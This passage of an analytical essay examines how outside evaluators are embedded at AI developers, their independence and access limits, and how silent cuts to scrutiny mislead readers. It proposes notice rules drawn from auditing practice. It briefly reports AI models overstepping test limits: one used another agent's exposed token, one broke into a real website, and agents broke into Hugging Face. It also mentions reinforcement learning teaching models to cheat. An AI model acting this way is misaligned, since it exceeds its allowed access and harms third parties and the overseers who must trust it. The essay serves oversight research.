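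OpenAI says that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so it is awkward that Transluce may not tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that the tests for such a model were inadequate, it could tell OpenAI but not the people who rely on the assessment. OpenAI and Transluce say they intend, but have not promised, a follow-on that would add more models and information about how test results influence release decisions.

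METR will look at a single reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for succeeding, which can also teach it to cheat. METR will set its own priorities within the run and choose which searches and experiments to carry out. This freedom is useful because OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed the most interesting failures. But if a different run produced a dangerous habit, METR would have no reason to find it. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than in METR's own proposal for such an assessment. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

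Goodfire is closer to a contractor, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks much like ordinary contract work. The public may benefit if the models become safer, but it should not count Goodfire's presence as a check on OpenAI in the way it might count Apollo's.

### Does this keep Altman's promise?

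Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. The critics argue that the November agreements do not fulfil this promise.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. "They help you find your blind spots," she said of employees, according to Boise State Public Radio. In the resident team example, tips from staff almost halved the mean detection delay, so these restrictions could delay detection considerably even if OpenAI hands over every document it has promised.

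Mowshowitz has a different objection, which is that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers this the main purpose of embedded evaluators. Apollo could find that a model is well behaved, and Transluce could approve of the tests, while managers ignored the company's rules for releasing the model. A compliance audit like the one in Illinois would at least cover this.

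Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that during his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the talks were needed when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni had fallen out with OpenAI, so his account calls for some care, but it is consistent with the terms the company later announced.

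Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replies that the company is giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. ITPro also quotes the company's plans to keep working with several independent organisations, some of which will do sustained work on site.

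These replies show that the limits are less rigid than they first appear, but an employee does not usually need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and instead linked the programme to the White House accord, which asks for less. According to Mowshowitz, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised METR's assignment as extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. This seems fair, since Apollo, Transluce and METR are credible choices and no law required OpenAI to admit them.

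"Employee-like" is also a vague standard, because companies hide many projects from most of their own staff. Even METR's team at Anthropic cannot see everything. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by comparing its assessors' permissions with those of a named internal team, as Anthropic did with its own risk assessors. Outsiders could then judge later agreements by whether they add access to messages, freer conversations with staff and the right to examine how the company makes decisions.

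### How far the bank-examiner comparison holds

Anthropic compares METR's team to bank examiners, who differ from embedded evaluators in how long they can stay, how much they can read and what they can do about what they find.

Individual bank examiners come and go, but the regulator's presence is permanent, and the bank cannot ask it to leave. Apollo's team will leave OpenAI after four months and Transluce's after six weeks, and the terms described above do not oblige OpenAI to invite either back. METR might stay longer at Anthropic, but only while both sides want it to. Embedded programmes could quite easily copy bank supervision's practice of rotating examiners. People who share an office for years tend to become friends, and a new examiner is more willing to question habits that everyone else has accepted.

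The team's small size is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He thinks six people who have to read everything employees see and also design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up. In the same article, however, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had asked for.

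METR's study of research speed offers a rough way to test Krell's claim. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Six people working full time for 48 weeks would have 288 person-weeks, enough for about ten studies of that size a year. Those studies would be useful if METR chose the right questions, but they would fall far short of a full examination of the company. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it may be able to expand, though people with the right skills may be harder to find than money.

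The largest difference between bank examiners and evaluators inside AI companies is their legal powers. Federal law allows examiners to look into all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Regulators can also fine a bank, order it to change its practices and remove its executives. If Anthropic ignored a warning from METR, METR could publish a critical report, but it could not order the company to do anything. Assessors at OpenAI have even less leverage where the company controls part of what they may publish.

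State officials have some of these powers. California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its programme, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that an assessor could only request. But lawsuits usually start after something has gone wrong and take years, so they complement resident evaluators rather than replace them.

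METR and Apollo intend to publish their embedded evaluators' reports, whereas banking regulators keep examination reports confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors. Publication matters more in AI because no regulator can issue orders based on the evaluators' findings, as a bank regulator can. If a report goes only to an AI company's management, it may lead to nothing.

Bank examiners also have more secure funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its money from fees it charges those banks, and they can't withhold the fees after a harsh report. The central fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI assessments would work similarly. At present, METR pays for its own work at Anthropic, apart from free computing, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

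#### Why companies want limits

Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Banks mostly do not have this worry. An AI company's evaluators may also work for its competitors, and a few remembered details about how to train a model could be very valuable to a competitor. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Evaluators can also be targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information. OpenAI's practice of keeping evaluators' computers on its premises is a sensible response to this risk because it limits what evaluators can take away without limiting what they can see. A rule against talking to unapproved employees does much less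 for security, because evaluators have already signed confidentiality agreements and employees could tell them little that is more sensitive than a model's training data.

### Evaluators who have other business with the developer

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's and Altman's pledges, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Their combined minimum of $2 billion is about 28 times what METR raised in its half-year of fundraising.

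On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

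Accenture struggles to meet the condition about other business because it also helps promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. If it published a damning report about Claude, it would be criticising a product that its consultants recommend to clients. It is debatable whether this business is "significant" for a firm of Accenture's size, and the letter does not define the word. Separate teams and managers would reduce the conflict, but both teams would still belong to a company that profits when more businesses adopt Claude.

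The letter does not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. Anthropic says that it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Evidence from Gujarat, where auditors hoped for repeat work from the factories that paid them, suggests that this change is worth making soon.

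ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. That makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, and its size means it could lose a client more easily than a small nonprofit could. But working for several developers could also give Accenture commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the whole industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

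METR meets the letter's conditions more easily, since it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's three conditions do not cover such ties. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but METR cannot do its work without access that Anthropic controls. Disclosing personal ties and adding a second evaluator with different connections would both help.

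According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire remains independent under the letter's ownership condition. But its founders may expect another offer, and readers of its published findings should know about OpenAI's interest.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only frontier developers that have announced programmes to embed outside evaluators. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, and xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, backed Amodei's call to slow down, but neither step gives outside evaluators a place to work inside these companies or access to their systems.

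Google and Meta gave METR some deeper access during its joint assessment in early 2026. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which would come seven to ten months after the first. A second assessment would let METR compare the same companies over time, which none of the embedded programmes can yet do, but most of the year would still go unobserved.

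## What goes wrong when scrutiny is reduced without notice?

An evaluator's silence is reassuring only if the evaluator could have found a problem and reported it. Customers, legislators and board members see what evaluators publish, but rarely know how much access the evaluators had. If a developer cuts that access and tells nobody, these people will be as reassured as before when evaluators report no problems, even though the evaluators are now less able to find them.

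### How much silence is worth

As an illustration, suppose that developers release 1,000 models and 100 of them have a serious problem. Evaluators examine every model, report 80% of the real problems and never raise a false alarm. They warn about 80 models and say nothing about the other 920, of which 20 have a problem. Someone who sees no warning about a model can therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it has a problem from 10% to 2.2% (20 in 920).

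Now suppose that every developer cuts access, so that evaluators catch only 20% of problems. They warn about 20 models, and 80 of the other 980 have a problem. The chance that a model with no warning has a problem is now 8.2%, but readers who have not heard about the cut still believe it is 2.2%. If a board that would delay a release over a chance above 5% is among those readers, it would let such a model go ahead.

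The error grows with each report that contains no warning. After four such reports, readers who assumed full access would put the chance at about 0.02%, when four rounds of reduced access justify lowering it only to 4.4%. Both figures treat each round as an independent attempt, which overstates how much repeated tests reveal, for the reasons given earlier.

#### Why the notice is itself evidence

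Developers choose when to cut access, and those with something to hide have more reason to do it. Suppose that developers cut access to 60% of models with a problem and 10% of the others. Of the 1,000 models, 60 with a problem and 90 without one would then get reduced scrutiny. A reader who knew only that access to a model had been cut should raise the estimated chance of a problem from 10% to 40%. With their remaining access, the evaluators would find 12 of the 60 problems, leaving 48 among the 138 reduced-access models that drew no warning. A reader who knows about the cut and sees no warning should therefore put the chance at about 35%.

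| What the reader knows | Silent cases with a problem | All silent cases | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every evaluator has full access | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| Every evaluator has reduced access | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| Some developers cut access, and this one announced a cut | 48 | 138 | 35% |
| Some developers cut access and always announce it, and this one did not | 8 | 818 | 1.0% |
| Some developers cut access, and nobody announces it | 56 | 956 | 5.9% |

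The last two rows show that secrecy also hurts developers who don't cut their evaluators' access. If cuts were reliably announced, a reader who heard of none at such a developer could estimate 1.0%. Without reliable notice, a careful reader has to allow for an unannounced cut at any developer, and the estimate rises to 5.9%.

Nobody has measured how often developers with and without problems cut access, so both rates are guesses, and the 35% figure depends heavily on them. If 30% of developers without a problem also made cuts, the figure would fall to 15%. If both groups made cuts equally often, a cut would not be evidence about the developer's motives, and the figure would be 8.2%. People who disagree about whether a cut is innocent are therefore partly disagreeing about how much more often developers with a problem make cuts like it.

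### Other ways an unannounced cut does harm

People also keep citing findings from before access was reduced. A report that evaluators wrote with good access stays online after the access ends, with no note to tell new readers of the change. Developers' own reports can go out of date too. In its current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. Reports can be up to six months apart, so someone who reads one five months after publication may be relying on a safeguard that the company has since changed.

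Deterrence weakens too, because the people whom scrutiny is meant to deter are often the first to learn that it has lapsed. An engineer who closes an evaluator's account, for example, knows the same day. In the earlier example, a developer could save $100,000 a week by secretly ceasing to review alerts, but risked losing $8 million at one randomly timed visit a year. If the auditor notices 80% of lapses, the expected penalty is about $123,000 a week, so the developer does better to keep reviewing alerts. If the auditor notices only 20%, the expected penalty falls to about $31,000 a week and the developer gains by stopping.

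Less scrutiny would make problems harder to find and, by weakening deterrence, more common. If the share of models with a serious problem rose from 10% to 20% after the cut, a model with no reported problem would still have a 17% chance of having one, about eight times what readers believe. The American pollution studies suggest that this concern is realistic, since the air around part-time monitors was dirtier when the monitors were off.

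Finally, nobody else knows to step in. There are only a few hundred specialists in the field, so a sensible evaluator avoids repeating work that another group appears to be doing. Suppose a second evaluator would catch half of the problems the first one now misses. If neither reported a problem, the chance that one exists would fall from 8.2% to 4.3%. But the second evaluator has no reason to volunteer if it thinks the first still has full access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it would also need to know that access had been reduced.

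### Anthropic's move from three months to six

Most of the public evidence on how developers change scrutiny comes from their published safety policies, because earlier versions remain available for comparison. These policies mainly govern the company's own tests, but outsiders depend on them too. Reviewers of risk reports work largely from the developer's results, and a compliance auditor checks the developer against its own policy. If a company halves the testing it promises, an auditor could correctly report full compliance both before and after the change.

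Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests every three months to account for improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning. The version of 15 October 2024 extended the interval to six months and kept a separate trigger for large increases in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. According to Anthropic's changelog, the shorter interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough tests and better methods.

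On its page of policy updates, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. It said the delay had allowed better work and that a six-month interval would avoid rushed tests. Because both the missed deadline and the change are public, anyone can challenge them, for example by arguing that the company missed a deadline and then moved it.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions the three-day delay but omits the longer interval, which the changelog includes. Someone who read only the announcement would have learned about the small lapse but not the larger change.

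Whether the change was wise depends on how much the tests improved. If tests run every three months each found 30% of existing problems, tests run every six months would need to find about 52% to keep the average delay the same under the delay formula. Anthropic gave a plausible explanation but no measurement that would show whether the tests improved enough.

Anthropic has announced bigger changes since. Under its earlier policies, it promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and published its reasoning the same day. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that a company would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their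 own policies. Announcing a change lets people debate it, but the change can still do harm.

In July 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of employees entitled to see a fully unredacted Risk Report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read one. Now the company promises to share it with at least 200 people. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that some material is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. But the change weakens a check on the company, because the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

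### The changes that critics called quiet

Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

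Critics accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard just before it had to meet it. The company had recorded the change, describing and defending the exclusion in the changelog it published with the new policy. It argued that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. But on its updates page, the company calls this a "minor revision" to a footnote, which understates a change to who the security has to keep out.

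A second dispute concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the next level of protections, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to those capabilities. Obsolete later clarified that a marked-up PDF on Anthropic's site discussed the change.

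Anthropic's documents partly support both sides. In the changelog for 31 March 2025, seven weeks before the release, the company said it had dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance because keeping it would add unnecessary complexity. On its updates page, the company referred to "minor updates" in the same version and mentioned a new promise to reconsider the thresholds whenever safeguards change, but not the promise it had dropped. The change was therefore public, but someone who read only the updates page would probably have thought that the policy had gained a commitment and lost none.

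Anthropic has also slightly loosened its rule on announcing policy changes. In its May 2025 policy, it promised to update the public version "before any changes take effect". In its July 2026 policy, it promises to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no time to object beforehand.

#### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI released the second version of its safety framework on 15 April 2025 with a public post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, writing that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and other experts praised its clearer risk categories.

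Adler's objection matters because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model doesn't otherwise show. His claim that OpenAI made the reductions quietly is harder to judge, because OpenAI published the document he was criticising. The fairest version of his complaint is that announcing a long document is not the same as announcing every reduction in it.

A different reduction in the same framework was easier to find. The first version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now measures only three "tracked categories" at each covered release: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Nuclear and radiological risks and most kinds of autonomy became "research categories", which OpenAI promises to review periodically. Persuasion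 is on neither list. OpenAI says in the framework that it reclassified autonomy because it did not yet understand well enough how those risks would arise.

OpenAI also said it changed how it tests because it was releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up. It promised "periodic deeper dives" to check that the quicker tests still worked, which resembles the mix of light and deep audits discussed earlier. However, OpenAI did not say in that passage how often it would do the deeper checks, so it could do them less often without breaking the promise.

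Vague promises generally make quiet reductions in scrutiny easier, because a company can do less without changing the wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, made a related point about the safeguards against misuse, approving of their direction but finding it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

Changes in who does the testing can also escape notice. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stopped running OpenAI's Preparedness team weeks earlier, which outsiders learned from his LinkedIn page. OpenAI had not publicly announced his predecessor's removal in July 2024 either. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had put a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of governance and divided the team's work among several other teams. That may have been an improvement,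 and evaluators may have known about it privately, but a reader of the old framework would have been wrong about who was responsible.

### Did OpenAI narrow outside testing in August 2026?

OpenAI said on 4 August 2026 that it would review how outsiders test its models. The announcement did not set new rules or remove anyone's access. OpenAI promised to examine in the coming weeks how it identifies higher-risk tests, agrees their scope and responds to requests for internet access or weaker safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). It would also review isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

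Two accidents prompted the review. The UK AI Security Institute had been testing whether models could break into simulated networks. It gave them live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. The institute had told the models which systems were off limits, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet.

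In the other accident, Irregular, a company that tests cybersecurity for OpenAI, left its test environment connected to the internet. A fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Irregular paused the tests while it fixed the problem.

Tighter controls are a reasonable response to such accidents, but the settings under review also make the tests informative. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a request it could have carried out, and one without internet access may fail because it lacks a tool that a real attacker would have. If OpenAI rejected more requests for these settings, evaluators could still publish reports on schedule while missing more of what the models can do. Readers would then make the mistake in the silence calculation, even though OpenAI had not ended anyone's access.

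OpenAI said it wanted to preserve the value of independent testing, but it does not appear to have published the outcome of its review. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, which shows that it still accepted some outside scrutiny. But those agreements mostly concern alignment and monitoring, so they provide little evidence about whether cybersecurity testers can still get weaker safeguards when they need them.

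### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Less than a month earlier, its chief executive had promised to allow embedded evaluators. Two of the three had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

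Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company told him in person it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

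Balesni similarly said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang argued that the firings would teach other employees not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

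OpenAI rejects this account. It says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that firing them had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It has not publicly described what they did. Mowshowitz accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private, but OpenAI's record makes him sceptical.

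The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. The researchers might have broken a real rule, and OpenAI might have enforced it more strictly because they were critics. An independent reviewer with access to the policy, the messages and the records of similar cases could check both. It would be particularly useful to know whether OpenAI had fired people for comparable lapses that did not involve safety organisations.

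The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping its promise on outside assessors. CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising contracts, and METR was among the organisations that signed in November. The worst of what the researchers feared therefore did not happen, though the terms were narrower than many had expected.

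#### When employees stop talking

The firings may have reduced how much evaluators learn, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand and OpenAI disputes it, but employees could become more careful even if they believed only part of it.

Suppose that evaluators find 80% of problems when staff talk freely and 50% when they do not. If staff stopped talking freely, the chance that a problem exists when evaluators report none would rise from 2.2% to 5.3%. This could happen without any manager deciding to reduce access, so nobody would think to announce it. The evaluators might not notice either, since they can't easily count the conversations that employees decided not to have.

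The letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Clear rules would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees who have to guess what is allowed will probably say less than the rules allow.

### Innocent reasons and how to test them

Developers have good reasons to reduce some kinds of scrutiny. The accidents that prompted OpenAI's review show that outside tests can harm third parties, and leaked documents or model weights could do even more damage. A company with a real security concern would mostly restrict where evaluators work, what equipment they use and what they can take away, and would apply similar limits to its own staff running the same tests. Security is a less convincing reason for forbidding an evaluator to ask about a particular subject, or for withholding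 a document the evaluator could safely read in a supervised room.

Cost can also be a good reason to reduce scrutiny. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, models whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI said this took a lot of resources, so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. Such a review can miss errors that repeating the work would catch, but OpenAI disclosed the substitution, so readers could allow for it. A developer that cited cost but refused an evaluator offering to supply its own money and computing power would need a better explanation.

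A company that claims to have a better method can run the old and new tests side by side before dropping the old one. Anthropic could have used two rounds of testing in 2024 to show that a slower, more thorough evaluation found things that the three-month version missed. Such a comparison takes far fewer resources than running both tests indefinitely, and a developer confident in its new method should be glad to publish the results.

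Timing is a useful but ambiguous clue to why a developer reduced scrutiny. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first had to apply it. That timing fits a company that had discovered it could not meet the standard, but it also fits one that had only just examined the standard closely and found part of it pointless. Someone who could read the internal discussion might be able to tell which happened. A cut in scrutiny that follows a critical report, or affects only the evaluator who wrote it, is harder to explain innocently.

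A cut by a developer that passed these tests would warrant less suspicion. In the silence calculation, developers with a problem were six times as likely as others to cut access. If a good explanation persuaded a reader that the ratio was only two to one for cuts of this kind, the chance of a problem, given silence, would fall from 35% to 15%. That is still about seven times the 2.2% the reader would have estimated without being told about the cut.

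## What notice should evaluators and monitoring committees receive when access or reporting changes?

Readers can adjust for a cut in scrutiny only if someone tells them. The American laws and the European Code do not expressly require developers to warn evaluators of such cuts, so for now that duty has to come from contracts or developers' own policies. Financial auditors and medical researchers have worked under similar duties for years, and AI contracts could borrow much from those duties.

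### Which changes should trigger a notice

A contract that lists the changes requiring notice leaves the developer less room to call a change minor than one that requires notice of any material change. The notice periods in the table are suggestions, because nobody has measured how much notice evaluators need.

| What changes | Example | Notice to the evaluator and the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer takes cyberattacks off the list of risks to examine | 20 business days |
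| Systems | An internal coding agent becomes off limits, or a new one starts work out of the evaluator's view | 20 business days, or before the new agent starts |
| Model version | A later or compressed version replaces the one under test | Before the evaluator's next test, and before release |
| Logs | Quarterly summaries replace weekly records | 20 business days |
| Staff contact | Employees start to need approval before talking to evaluators | 20 business days |
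| Reporting interval | A report moves from every three months to every six | 20 business days before the next report was due |
| Publication rights | The developer gains a veto | 20 business days, and only for work that has not started |
| Funding | The developer ends free use of its models | Three months |
| Termination | The developer ends the contract early | Three months, with a right to publish a final report |

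According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs twenty business days. An evaluator who gets that much notice can finish one more evaluation with the old access and record what the developer is about to take away. Changes to funding and terminations need longer notice because evaluators have salaries to pay and may have to find other money.

The row on systems covers additions as well as removals. If an evaluator can examine all four of a developer's internal models and the developer adds four more that the evaluator can't examine, its existing access is unchanged, but it can now vouch for only half of the models.

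Evaluators should also give notice when their own potential conflicts of interest change. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1 for asking only whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors. One member of the METR team that measured Anthropic's research speed was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". A duty to report job talks, new donors and new investors when they arise would reveal such conflicts.

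### How public companies report a change of auditor

When an American public company changes its auditor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives it four business days to report the change on a public form, the 8-K. The company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined reappointment or was dismissed, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the decision. It must also describe any serious disagreement it had with the auditor during the past two financial years or since then, including disagreements about the scope of the audit and those they later resolved.

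The company must also give the former auditor a copy of the disclosure by the day of filing and ask it for a letter to the SEC stating whether it agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. The company must request the letter early enough to file it within ten business days, and must file it within two business days of receiving it. Executives tempted to describe a dispute as a routine change therefore know that the auditor will be asked to confirm their account in public.

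A similar rule for AI would need only a page or two. The developer would have to publish what had changed, and any recent disagreements about scope, within four business days of ending an evaluator's contract or cutting its access. The evaluator's letter would follow, and the contract would have to exempt it from the non-disclosure agreement.

The SEC's rule has two weaknesses that an AI contract could avoid. The company does not have to explain why it dismissed the auditor, and the public learns of the change only afterwards. These weaknesses are tolerable in accounting because a new auditor has to examine the same books. An AI developer that drops an evaluator might not replace it, so evaluators need advance notice, and the developer should have to give a reason.

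### What auditors do when a client withholds evidence

International Standard on Auditing 705, which auditors in many countries follow, sets out what an auditor does when managers restrict the auditor's work. The auditor asks the managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee them, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence.

If the auditor cannot get the evidence another way, its response depends on how much the missing evidence could matter. When the possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part. When the effects could be widespread, the auditor must resign if that is practicable and legal, or else disclaim an opinion, which means stating that it cannot reach one.

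The American standard, AS 3105, is stricter about restrictions that the client imposes. If these significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. An accidental fire that destroys the records leaves the auditor with just as little evidence, but a client's decision to withhold them is itself a reason for suspicion, as in the silence calculation.

An AI evaluator could follow the same steps. If a developer withdrew access to one set of training records, the evaluator might still reach conclusions about everything else. If the developer stopped all private conversations with staff, the evaluator would find it hard to tell which conclusions were unaffected and might have to withhold its overall judgement. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government website, ISED similarly asks evaluators to report enough for readers to judge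 an evaluation's quality and limits.

Financial auditors have more leverage than AI evaluators, though. The SEC generally does not accept accounts if the auditor has limited or withheld its opinion because the audit's scope was restricted, so managers usually lift the restriction. An AI developer can still release a model after an evaluator declines to reach a conclusion about it.

### When to withdraw an old finding

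People who read only the previous report, which is still online, won't see a scope limitation added to the next one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach explicit assumptions and "validity conditions" to each finding, and that findings be automatically deprecated when a key assumption fails. Suppose an auditor finds that a model's safeguards block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor could make that finding conditional on the developer keeping the same model and classifiers and granting no general exemption for business customers. If the developer later grants such an exemption, the finding lapses that day, even if nobody has shown that the safeguards got worse.

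This works best when findings are specific. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building evaluations around a developer's individual safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. An auditor who has judged four claims separately can withdraw one judgment and keep the other three, which isn't possible with a single verdict on the whole company.

Evaluators also need to record which evidence supports which conclusion. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers try to indicate where non-public evidence informed their conclusions. They also relied on material from their previous review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. If some of that material turned out to be wrong, METR would have to revisit both reviews.

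When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it promised to update its review if Anthropic's public version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. This promise covers changes to the report, but not later changes to the model or its safeguards.

#### Precedents in accounting and product safety

If an American public company concludes that investors should no longer rely on its past accounts, or its auditor warns that they should not rely on a past audit report, the company must say so publicly within four business days. If the company refuses to act, American auditing standards direct the auditor to notify regulators and, where feasible, anyone it knows is relying on the report. An AI evaluator could do the same if a developer refused to act, provided its contract allowed it to contact regulators and the people relying on its report.

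Accountants withdraw a report because of facts that already existed when they signed it, not because the business has changed since. Everyone understands that last year's report describes last year, but people use an AI safety finding to decide whether to trust a model today, so product certification is a closer parallel. Under the European Union's AI Act, some high-risk systems, mainly for biometric identification, may need a certificate from an outside assessor called a notified body. The provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. These rules do not cover general-purpose models as such, but they show that European lawmakers thought a duty to warn assessors of changes was workable.

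#### What could go wrong with automatic withdrawal

Automatically withdrawing favourable findings could discourage useful changes. If any edit to a system prompt cancelled a finding, a developer might delay a fix like Anthropic's for Mythos 5 until after an important sale.

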